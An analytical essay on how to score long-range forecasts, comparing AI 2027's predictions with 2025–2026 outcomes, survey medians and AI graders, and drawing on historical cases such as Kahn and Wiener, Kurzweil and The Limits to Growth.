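*AI 2027* predicted in a footnote that agents in mid-2025 would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified. According to the AI Futures Project, the best score rose from 72% to 74.5%. *AI 2027* gave no probability, so to calculate the likelihood ratio, we treat 85% as its median forecast, which means a 50% chance of a score at least that high. The rival forecast, invented for this example, gives a 20% chance of a score of 85% or more.

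| Method | Grade | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Miss | Half a point if the grader accepts near misses |
| Correctness times difficulty | 0 out of 10 | 4 if it counts as a near miss and the prediction as above trend |
| Pace multiplier | 0.19 | 0.67 if repeated attempts at each problem count |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.63 | 0.83 if the rival had said 40% |

The pace multiplier makes this miss look severe if repeated attempts don't count, and like a modest delay if they do. The likelihood ratio is the same either way, because *Checking in on AI-2027* reported 80% with repeated attempts, which is still below 85%. A reader who had thought the two views equally probable would lower the scenario's share from 50% to 38%. The penalty is moderate because the rival forecast gave a miss a high probability, but not certainty.

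The date of grading can matter as much as the method. *AI 2027* also predicted a score of 65% on OSWorld for mid-2025. When OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* guessed that the agent would score below that. The best score was 62% by late September, and another system reached 70% on 3 October. *Checking in on AI-2027* then called the forecast "remarkably accurate", but a grader with a firm August deadline would have marked it wrong.

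### What other forecasters expected of 2025

Calculating the likelihood ratio requires an actual competing forecast. The closest thing to one is the AI 2025 forecasting survey, run by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Its 421 respondents answered around the start of 2025, before *AI 2027* came out.

The AI Digest recruited the survey's respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media, according to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Half of the respondents expected machines that beat human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The survey therefore compares *AI 2027* mostly with the forecasts of people who shared much of its outlook.

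Besides SWE-bench, OSWorld and FrontierMath, the survey covered two other technical tests. The median forecast for RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, was 1.1, and the best score was 1.13. Respondents expected a top score of 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but the best system scored 82%. They overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

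Three questions overlap with *AI 2027* closely enough to compare.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 88% by the end of 2025 | 74.5% by mid-2025, 80.9% by the end of the year |
| OSWorld | 65% by mid-2025 | 60% by the end of 2025 | 62% in late September, 72.6% by the end of the year |
| Annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion for the leading company | $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | About $20 billion for OpenAI, $30.4 billion for the three |

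*AI 2027* did better than the survey on revenue, somewhat better on OSWorld, and worse on SWE-bench. Part of its advantage on revenue came from being published later. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far too low.

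Forecasts made a few weeks apart could differ greatly. On FrontierMath, the median forecast made before OpenAI announced o3 was about 30% below the final result, while the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. *AI 2027* appeared even later, so a fair comparison would give the survey's respondents the same extra months of news.

Unlike *AI 2027*, the survey also asked for ranges that respondents were 80% sure would contain the answer, and about a third of respondents gave them. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of these ranges should contain the answer over many questions. On SWE-bench 87% did, but on revenue only 58% did. Many respondents were therefore both wrong about revenue and too sure of their forecasts.

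For four questions, respondents gave plain probabilities that OpenAI would raise its rating of a particular category of danger. OpenAI dropped one category, persuasion, and raised its ratings for the other three.

| Danger | Median probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 60% | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Biological, chemical and similar weapons | 30% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| AI acting on its own | 65% | 0.12 | 0.43 |
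| Average | | 0.26 | 0.72 |

Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25 and 0.69, so these medians did slightly worse. Most of the penalty came from one underestimate, and three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters. But the example shows that a small set of stated probabilities can be graded without arguing about what the forecasters meant.

The most useful survey result for judging *AI 2027*'s later steps is that people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 forecast AI's test scores about as accurately as people who expected this later. The first group's forecasts were more aggressive. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. So you could tell little from the accuracy of someone's forecasts of AI's 2025 test scores about whether they expected transformative AI before or after 2030.

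### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

A wider range of forecasters did worse in Todd's October 2026 comparison, where almost everyone except company leaders had expected too little progress. Readers would have done well to expect whatever the leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to eighteen months.

Todd included his own misses. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents, who expected fast progress, had predicted 40% for the end of 2025, so on this test they clearly beat the broader panel Todd had joined.

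The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and Alpöge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude's help in November. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that even in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of the year. Their Brier score on the question is 0.90 and their logarithmic score is 3.0. Anyone who had publicly said 25% would have a likelihood ratio of 5 over them. *AI 2027* gets no such credit, because it gave the event no probability.

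Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Both forecasts were too low, and they covered different companies and dates, so they don't show which forecaster understood revenue better.

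Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, but his main evidence is the 70–90% pace that its own team calculated. He also chose his examples after seeing how they turned out. Several of them measure the same fast progress, so a forecaster who expected slower progress would miss all of those. Forecasters who expected slower progress did fine on other subjects. Todd and most of the others correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by late 2026.

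Todd's evidence counts heavily against the view that AI was about to stall, but it does much less to distinguish *AI 2027* from forecasts of rapid progress without an intelligence explosion.

It would also be useful to compare the scenario with a simple trend line. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and subject experts were almost equally accurate on short-run questions. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but neither beat simple algorithms. If a scenario's early predictions are no more accurate than an extrapolation of past data, their success is little evidence that the author understands what happens after the trend breaks.

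### Who picks the predictions and who grades them

Authors tend to grade their own predictions generously. The futurist Ray Kurzweil counted 102 of 108 of his predictions as correct. *Assessing Kurzweil* found that outside graders put his accuracy below 50%, and that slightly more than a tenth of his predictions were impossible to decide. The AI Futures Project has been harder on itself, reporting the less flattering of its averages, but readers shouldn't have to rely on authors to grade themselves fairly.

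Scoring a story starts with deciding which of its sentences are predictions. Spicer tried using AI to do this for a newspaper article by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. OpenAI's GPT-4o found 6 predictions in one run and 17 in another, and the later o1 model found between 12 and 17. In a typical run, the AI found ten of the fourteen predictions that Arb had listed, and gave seven of those the same mark as Arb. It sometimes combined several claims about space into one prediction, which could change the hit rate because the combined claims would count only once.

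The early 2025 test of o3-mini on Kokotajlo's 2021 essay had similar problems. The model merged predictions, assigned the wrong years to some, and graded one about 2030 as though its date had already passed.

Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch later built a far more capable grader from three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 deciding when they disagreed. It graded 1,499 questions about late 2025. An expert who checked 100 of them by hand, at about 13 minutes each, found four mistakes. In two of them, the grader gave a verdict when the question should have been cancelled because the required data didn't exist. Without Opus, the Gemini copies would not have cancelled any questions.

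An AI's tendency to rarely label questions unanswerable is a bigger problem when it scores stories. FutureSearch's system had filtered out ambiguous questions, but a story's sentences haven't been filtered that way, so the AI will confidently score claims that are too ambiguous to score.

Adding more AI graders doesn't help much. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three models the same evidence on 1,189 prediction-market questions. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a confidence-weighted vote 83.4%. When the models debated, accuracy fell to about 76%, because some models abandoned correct answers in favor of wrong ones that other models gave confidently. The models also tended to make the same mistakes. They were small or dated even at the time of the study, so current ones would probably do better.

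Kota's most useful finding is that when all three models agreed and were highly confident, they were right 97.9% of the time. These cases made up 47% of the questions, and humans could settle the rest. Accuracy was lowest on ambiguous subjects, falling below two-thirds on questions about companies and cryptocurrency.

Better models won't remove disputes over what a prediction means. Aschenbrenner predicted $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), a ledger that AI helps to compile, counts this as confirmed because the total cloud revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon is more than $270 billion. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* does not count it, because the most generous estimate of revenue from AI itself was about $60 billion. Only a definition of AI revenue written down in 2024 could have settled the dispute.

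### A protocol for the next scenario

Someone who publishes a scenario could make it much easier to grade by taking the following steps.

1. On the day of publication, list the claims to be graded, with a deadline and a source that will settle each one. Group claims that share a cause, and fix how much each group will count.
2. Ask someone who hasn't read the scenario to write questions about the same years, and answer those too. This exposes important events that the story leaves out.
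3. Give each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps it depends on have happened. Divide the possible dates into ranges, so that "a year late" has its own probability.
4. Collect probabilities for the same questions, on the same day, from people who doubt the later steps. Add a panel of forecasters and a simple trend line.
5. Use graders with no stake in the result, and hide from them who made which forecast. Let them rule a claim too vague to grade. AI can settle the clear cases, and people the rest.
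6. Publish every forecaster's logarithmic score, with all the misses, the number of claims too vague to grade and any major event that none of the questions covered.

Cost used to be a good reason to skip the fourth step. Alexander points out that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, so anyone can get a second opinion on every step of a story. But AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress. About a year earlier, they also did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these.

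Conditional probabilities are easy to misread as claims about cause. An intelligence explosion might be more likely given coding agents because the agents help cause it, or because the same breakthrough produces both. Anyone choosing a policy needs to know which, but a reader who only wants to predict what will follow the agents can use the conditional probability either way.

Here is how the scoring might look for three steps, with invented numbers. Each probability assumes that the steps above it have happened.

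| Step | Author | Rival | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents write most of a leading company's code | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| AI makes that company's research several times faster | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.57 |
| An intelligence explosion follows within a year | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.74 |

If all three happen, the evidence favours the author's view by nearly 14 to 1, but the agents' arrival contributes a factor of only 1.14. If the agents arrive on time and research doesn't speed up, the combined ratio is 1.14 × 0.57, or 0.65, which favours the rival even though the author's first prediction came true. The third forecast then isn't scored, because its condition was never met.

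## What old technology forecasts show about accuracy and track records

Scoring a new scenario under these rules would take years, but the target dates of many forecasts from the 1960s to the 1990s have already passed. Those forecasts can show how quickly accuracy falls as people predict further ahead, and whether people who were right about early events are usually right about later ones. Both matter for *AI 2027* because its predictions range from only months ahead in the first chapters to five years ahead in the last.

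### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* listed 100 technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each one from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). An innovation passed if its average rating was 2 or lower.

About 45% of the forecasts passed. The experts gave some of their best marks to cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright sorted the list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, but in every other field, about half or fewer were right. He thought this was because computing was already becoming steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967.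 Falling costs let more people experiment, which kept the trend going.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these opinions. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers the charitable reading that they gave each innovation perhaps a 65–90% chance, but rejects it because they also printed a list of 25 "less likely" innovations, some of which they gave chances as high as 83%. If they gave each innovation on the main list a 90% chance, their Brier score was about 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

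Karnofsky thinks people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right but state them with far too much confidence. On this view, readers can learn something from such forecasts by ignoring how confident the forecasters sound.

### How quickly accuracy falls

Three later studies give very different impressions of how well people forecast over long periods. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) graded about 300 forecasts for a project sponsored by the US Defense Department. Mullins, a member of that team, extended the work to population, energy and the economy in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). It took 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, 435 of which could be checked. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected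 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a thriller by an army intelligence officer.

| Study | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | The event happened near the predicted date | 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead, 14% for longer ones |
| Mullins | The event happened near the predicted date | 34% at ten years, 33% at 11–20 years, 36% beyond 20 years |
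| Kott and Perconti | The technology existed by 2020 | 76% on average, with partial credit |

The two studies that required the right date counted a forecast as near it if the error was within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years, and a thirty-year forecast by up to nine. The long-range forecasts that Fye and colleagues graded did much worse despite this wider margin. Mullins found no such decline, but she had no short-range forecasts for comparison, and the wider margin could also hide a loss of precision. All three of her success rates are above the 21% her model gave for random guessing.

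Most of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from the grading rule. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if someone, anywhere in the world, had tested a working system, offered it for sale or used it, however early. Ten senior army scientists made the judgments. Kott and Perconti also removed the original caveats, so that "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available", and left out statements too vague to grade. They did not count important technologies that none of the five works had predicted.

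So a forecaster can be good at predicting what will happen but poor at predicting when. Fye and colleagues found this too. Experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, while forecasts based on numerical data were more accurate about dates. This supports the AI Futures Project's practice of extending a scenario's timeline when events arrive late. But most of these forecasts concerned single developments, whereas a delay in a scenario can change what happens next by giving governments and rival companies more time to respond.

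Forecasts about computing again did well in the newer studies. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, though they couldn't tell why from their data. Kott and Perconti gave predictions about gathering, processing and sending information an average score of 87%, compared with 65% for predictions about weapons, vehicles and protection. Predictions about sensors scored 95%, while those about weapons fired at a visible target scored 50%. The early chapters of *AI 2027* are mostly about computing, but the robot factories and biological weapons in its last chapters are physical technologies.

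Kott and Perconti graded forecasts on whether a technology was ready, not whether armies had adopted it, because adoption depends on politics and on whether a war breaks out. The high score they gave is therefore weak evidence that forecasters can predict how institutions will respond to a technology.

In Mullins's comparison of methods, forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 30% for forecasts from scenarios and games and 16% for expert opinion. The gap between trends and scenarios is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may have causes other than the methods themselves. Economic forecasts, more than half of which came from scenarios, succeeded only 18% of the time, the lowest rate of any subject. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a single report published in 1964.

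### Three novelists and Ray Kurzweil

Karnofsky wanted to test people who had become famous for something other than being right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because he remembered hearing them called the "Big Three" of science fiction. Arb Research, a consultancy, searched 475 files of their non-fiction and graded the predictions for correctness and difficulty. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and leaves out those that Arb marked as ambiguous or near misses.

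| Writer | All predictions | What technology could do | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% of 52 | 73% of 15 | 48% of 21 |
| Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 58% of 24 |
| Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 6% of 17 |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books, and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. He also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke was right about as often, but Karnofsky was less impressed because many of Clarke's correct predictions were that progress would be fairly unexciting.

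Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were all better at predicting what technology could do than how it would affect the economy or culture. Their predictions about those effects were right 32% of the time for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 19% for Heinlein. Scorecards of AI scenarios show the same pattern, although these three wrote decades earlier about different technologies. The numbers are rough, partly because most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions.

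Karnofsky thinks modern forecasts of advanced AI deserve more trust than these older ones, because the forecasters have spent far longer weighing evidence and often state probabilities. He adds that even a record like Asimov's would justify taking such forecasts seriously. This is a reason to prepare for an intelligence explosion but doesn't show that one is likely.

A 1999 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil allows a more direct test of how accuracy changes with distance, because it made predictions for both 2009 and 2019. Karnofsky reports that graders found the predictions for 2009 true about as often as false. For 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one, and 52% were flatly false. Among the predictions that graders could judge true or false, Kurzweil's hit rate therefore fell from about a half to about a quarter when he looked ten years further ahead. His results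 for 2009 would have been a poor guide to his accuracy for 2019.

Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy vary widely by grader. He once graded 147 of his own predictions and counted 127 (86%) as correct. Among the outside graders in *Assessing Kurzweil*, the harshest group marked 30% of his predictions for 2009 true and 57% false. Readers who require every part of a prediction to be right have put his accuracy at 20% or less. But many of his predictions were bold and had several parts, so even 30% is much better than chance.

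Kurzweil expected progress to speed itself up, as it does in the later chapters of *AI 2027*. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would be gaining more than a year. The actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and life expectancy had been rising in roughly a straight line for decades. He also expected the growth of computing power to accelerate when chip engineers widely expected it to slow. The engineers knew about approaching physical limits that a curve drawn through past data doesn't show.

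Forecasts of accelerating progress could still be right. Kokotajlo and Lifland propose a specific cause, AI doing AI research, and people can look for evidence of it. Kurzweil's record is a reason to do that instead of assuming the trend will continue.

### Why these studies settle so little

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, hoping to learn how far to trust long-range forecasts. He concluded in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that we can learn very little from the historical record.

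Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A chess computer might satisfy that description or fall far short of it. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so readers can't check whether they were overconfident. Nobody asked ordinary informed people the same questions at the time, so nobody knows how hard the questions were. People who argue about long-range forecasting usually choose famous hits or famous failures to suit their case.

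Muehlhauser found further problems in Mullins's study after it was finished. The study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would *first* happen. In 1975, for example, NASA predicted which antennas its deep-space stations would have in 1985. NASA had not said when the stations would first have them, but the study marked the forecast wrong by 13 years because it judged that they were already there in 1972. A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women in work in 1990 at 55.2%. The real figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the study counted a failure because the share had passed 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser advised against drawing any major conclusion from the results. Mullins's steady success rate is therefore poor evidence that how far ahead a forecast looks makes no difference to its accuracy.

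Muehlhauser also questioned the popular claim that psychologist Philip Tetlock's research showed political experts' accuracy falling to chance within five years. The experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead and about 13% over longer periods, mostly three to five years. This decline was smaller than he had expected from how people described the research.

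### Whether accurate forecasters stay accurate

Few studies follow the same forecasters long enough to show whether early success lasts. The blog post *On Futurism* illustrates the difficulty by imagining an eighty-year-old who has completed three rounds of twenty-year forecasts. Almost nobody has such a record, and anyone who does has little time left to use it. A commenter pointed out that the rounds could overlap, with new forecasts every few years.

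Forecasting skill does persist over shorter periods. The Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters by their past results. In data that Open Philanthropy reproduces, superforecasters were still well above chance about 375 days before a question closed, and roughly as accurate as they were at 125 days. Ordinary participants were close to chance at 375 days. But most of the project's forecasts were made only one to six months ahead, and the questions were usually about familiar types of event.

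Identifying skilled forecasters also takes many questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers to start with thousands of forecasters and about a hundred questions if they have the resources. A scenario has one author or team and perhaps a few dozen claims, many of which depend on one another.

In the longest test, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) graded forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. People had predicted which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether national borders would change, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The researchers thought long-range forecasters would have a fair chance on these questions because nuclear status and borders rarely change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

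*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentaries on the study, argues that the study undercut two common generalisations: that specialists in world politics struggle to beat well-informed generalists, and that accuracy always falls as forecasts look further ahead. The study is the best evidence that knowledge of a subject can remain useful for decades. But it compares groups, so it doesn't show whether the individuals who did best after five years also did best after 25. The specialists also had an advantage on nuclear weapons but not on borders, although both belong to international politics. And the late chapters of *AI 2027* describe events that would be very fast and unprecedented, almost the opposite of what Tetlock and his colleagues chose to study.

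The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for a connection between near-term accuracy and views about long-term danger. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 several times higher than superforecasters did. The two groups did almost equally well on the short-run questions, so their scores gave no reason to prefer either group's extinction estimate. A large difference in accuracy might have been informative, but it would still have measured accuracy only on questions about the next few years.

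### A hundred authors

People usually hear about a forecaster after a correct forecast. Tetlock has written that some "odd lucky hits" are inevitable when many people make many forecasts, and readers may mistake a lucky forecaster for an expert.

Suppose 100 authors with no forecasting skill each publish an AI scenario containing ten early predictions, and each prediction has an independent 50% chance of coming true. Each author has about a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right, so on average five or six of the 100 will do so. The chance that at least one author gets nine or ten right is about two in three. Journalists interview the successful authors and forget the others. On their next ten predictions, the successful authors will still get five right on average.

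Now suppose ten of the 100 authors do have skill, and each of their predictions has an 80% chance of coming true. About seven of them should get at least eight of ten right, as should about five of the other 90. An author with a score that high therefore has about a 58% chance of having skill, up from 10% before the score was known. On average, such an author should get 6.7 of the next ten predictions right, fewer than the first time. If only one of the 100 authors had skill, a high score would raise the chance from 1% to only 11%.

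A high score is therefore good evidence about the author who earned it, but very weak evidence that forecasting skill exists, because at least one author would almost certainly score high by luck alone. To find out whether skill exists, a reader has to count all the high scores. Luck would produce five or six, while about twelve would point to skill. Readers can make that count only if someone has kept the failed scenarios.

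Luck is even harder to recognise when predictions share a cause. Suppose 100 authors each just guess whether AI progress will be fast or slow, and all ten of their predictions follow from that guess. Whichever happens, about 50 authors will probably get all ten right.

In *Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues regraded 68 well-known stock market forecasters, giving more weight to specific and longer-range predictions. According to a summary by the research firm CXO Advisory, about 40% were right between 40% and 50% of the time, about four forecasters were right 70–80% of the time, and about two were right only 10–20% of the time. An investor who heard only about the top four might think that experts can predict the market. Those four may have had skill, but we would need to check their later forecasts to find out.

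### Whether Kokotajlo was one of the lucky ones

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay became famous after readers saw how much of it had come true, so its record may be due to luck. Luck is a more plausible explanation if many people wrote similar essays. A LessWrong grader marked 19 of the essay's 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 as right. Suppose an author without skill would get each prediction right a third of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting 19 or more right would be about 0.9%. If 100 such authors had written similar essays, there would be about a 58% chance that at least one did this well. With only ten, the chance would be about 8%.

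Someone could check whether luck explains the accuracy of Kokotajlo's essay by collecting every detailed, year-by-year AI scenario from around 2021, including the forgotten ones, and grading them all in the same way. Kokotajlo has challenged his critics to produce an equally detailed story from that year. Luck becomes a poor explanation if they find hardly any, but his essay looks much less remarkable if they find dozens and most did badly.

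The calculation also assumes that the predictions were independent, which they weren't. Many of the hits follow from the single idea that language models would keep improving and become useful chatbots. A grader could group the predictions by cause and check whether Kokotajlo also did well on subjects this idea doesn't cover. So far the results are mixed. He anticipated American chip controls but was wrong about a split internet and about new factories easing the chip shortage.

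It would also help to know what other informed people expected in 2021. Kokotajlo recalls that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic told him the essay seemed about right. Their agreement is evidence against a lucky guess, because it suggests he reasoned from what people close to the technology could see. But it also means he shares the credit with them. His advantage over the general public may have come from paying attention to AI before most people did, and many more do now.

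A good track record may only reflect selection, and the best check is a second set of predictions from an author whom readers had already singled out. *AI 2027* is such a set. When it came out, Scott Alexander was already citing Kokotajlo's 2021 essay as a reason to take it seriously. Readers had singled out Kokotajlo before they could know how *AI 2027* would turn out, so selection can't explain its results. Progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* predicted, but it was more accurate than the AI Digest survey on two of the three measures that both predicted. That is a respectable result but not a large advantage over other people who followed AI closely, and three questions are too few to measure a small one.

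Kokotajlo considers *AI 2027* a harder forecast than the essay because the scenario goes on to describe an intelligence explosion. He has said it will be a huge achievement if *AI 2027* looks as accurate in 2029 as the essay did in 2025.

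## Two long tests: The Limits to Growth and the high-emissions climate scenario

In two well-known cases, researchers checked the early part of a long scenario against years of data and cited the match as a reason to take the later part seriously. One scenario comes from *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller that warned that the world economy could collapse. The other is RCP8.5, a pathway that climate scientists use to model the effects of very high greenhouse gas emissions.

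### How the standard run reaches collapse

The Club of Rome, a group concerned with global problems, commissioned *The Limits to Growth* from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team built World3, a computer model that treats the world as a single economy and calculates how population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources affect one another from 1900 to 2100. They adjusted the model until it roughly reproduced the years up to 1970, then ran a dozen scenarios. The book concluded that if growth continued unchanged, the most probable result was "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity", as quoted in Reason's *The Limits of The Limits to Growth*.

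The best-known scenario, the standard run, keeps the economic and social relationships of 1900 to 1970. The Australian physicist Graham Turner describes how it ends in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014):

1. Population and industry grow, using up resources. Until about half of the original resources are gone, extracting them takes only 5% of the world's capital, meaning its machinery and equipment.
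2. The remaining resources are harder to reach. By the time 30% are left, extraction takes half of all capital.
3. Too little capital is left to replace worn-out machinery elsewhere, so industrial output per person falls steeply from about 2015.
4. Farming and health care decline too. The death rate rises from about 2020, and from about 2030 the population shrinks by roughly half a billion per decade.

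The collapse therefore depends on the steep rise in extraction costs in step 2. Before that, the standard run shows ordinary growth.

### Turner's comparisons with the data

*A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality* (Turner, 2008) tested three of the scenarios against data for 1970 to 2000. These were the standard run; "comprehensive technology", which has almost unlimited resources, doubled crop yields and much less pollution; and "stabilized world", which adds social changes such as two-child families. For each of eight variables, Turner measured the scenario's difference from the data in 2000, the error in its rate of change, and its typical error over the whole period. The table shows the differences in 2000 as percentages of the real figures. Ranges reflect uncertain or alternative data.

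| Variable | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| Birth rate | 15 | 5 | −30 |
| Death rate | 40 | −10 | 0 |
| Food per person | −5 | 100 | 25 |
| Industrial output per person | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Services per person | −5 to 30 | 35 to 80 | 45 to 90 |
| Resources remaining | −25 to −5 | 0 to 30 | −10 to 20 |
| Pollution | 15 | −55 | −55 |

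The standard run clearly fitted best, and its typical error was below 20% for everything except the death rate. The other two scenarios had already diverged from it by 2000, so the data could distinguish between the scenarios. But those two describe worlds that adopted sweeping new technologies or policies in the 1970s, and the real world did not. Turner didn't test the most important rival, a scenario in which the world carries on much as before and never collapses.

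Every scenario in the book still showed growth in 2000. Turner estimated that 76% to 91% of the world's energy resources remained then, so extraction had not begun to take much more capital. Extending his lower estimate put a noticeable increase in the capital needed at about 2030. Thirty years of data had therefore tested the growth in the standard run, but not the mechanism that ends it.

Turner acknowledged that only a collapse, or good independent evidence about the model's thresholds, could fully confirm the standard run. He argued that the fit was still some evidence for the model, because a serious flaw in one part of such an interconnected model would probably cause errors in the others. But his results show that errors can also cancel out. The standard run matched the world's population almost exactly because its birth and death rates were both too high.

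In 2014 Turner extended the comparison to 2010, found that the standard run still fitted best, and concluded that the world appeared to be on the cusp of collapse. This time he also looked for evidence of the mechanism. Estimates suggested that producers got 10 to 20 units of energy from oil for each unit they used to extract it, so extraction took 5–10% of the energy produced. That is close to the share of capital that goes to extraction in World3 when half the resources are gone.

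This is better evidence about a collapse than a matching population curve, because it concerns the cause. But it matches World3 only at the point where extraction costs start to climb, and doesn't show that they will climb as steeply as the model assumes. When Turner made extraction cheaper in World3, the collapse was delayed by one or two decades and was more severe.

The economist John Quiggin called Turner's date of 2015 "a pretty big call" when it was less than four months away, and reopened the discussion a year later in *Is global collapse imminent?* (Quiggin, 2015). A steep fall in industrial output from 2015 would have separated the standard run from continued growth, but it didn't happen on time. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) found that industrial growth had slowed in recent years but found no turning point yet. *The Limits to Growth* had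 warned readers not to take its dates too precisely, so this miss counts more against Turner's timing than against the idea of an eventual collapse.

### Better data and a refitted model

*Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) repeated the test with newer data and a 2004 version of World3. It added two variables (human welfare and ecological footprint) and a scenario with twice the standard run's resources. The last column counts how many of the ten variables each scenario fitted best, with ties counted for every scenario involved.

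| Scenario | What happens | Closest fits |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual (the standard run) | Resources run short and the economy collapses | 4 |
| Business as usual with double the resources | Pollution causes a collapse | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | The cost of technology causes a decline, but no collapse | 7 |
| Stabilized world | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

After forty years, the standard run was no longer the best fit, though the change of model version may be part of the reason. Only one of the two scenarios that now fitted best ends in collapse. Herrington explained in an article for the Club of Rome that she couldn't tell the two apart because they diverge significantly only after 2020.

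The scenarios differed very little on some variables. For human welfare, all four were between 1% and 4% below the real figure. The comprehensive technology scenario was the best fit for that variable only because its rate of change was off by 40%, within the 50% Herrington allowed, while the double-resources scenario's was off by 62%. She noted that another year's data could change such a result.

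Herrington still concluded that growth in industry, food and welfare would stop within about a decade, because the two leading scenarios both show this. But both scenarios come from the same model, World3. Their agreement is evidence about the world only if the limits in World3 are correct, and data from years of growth can't establish that.

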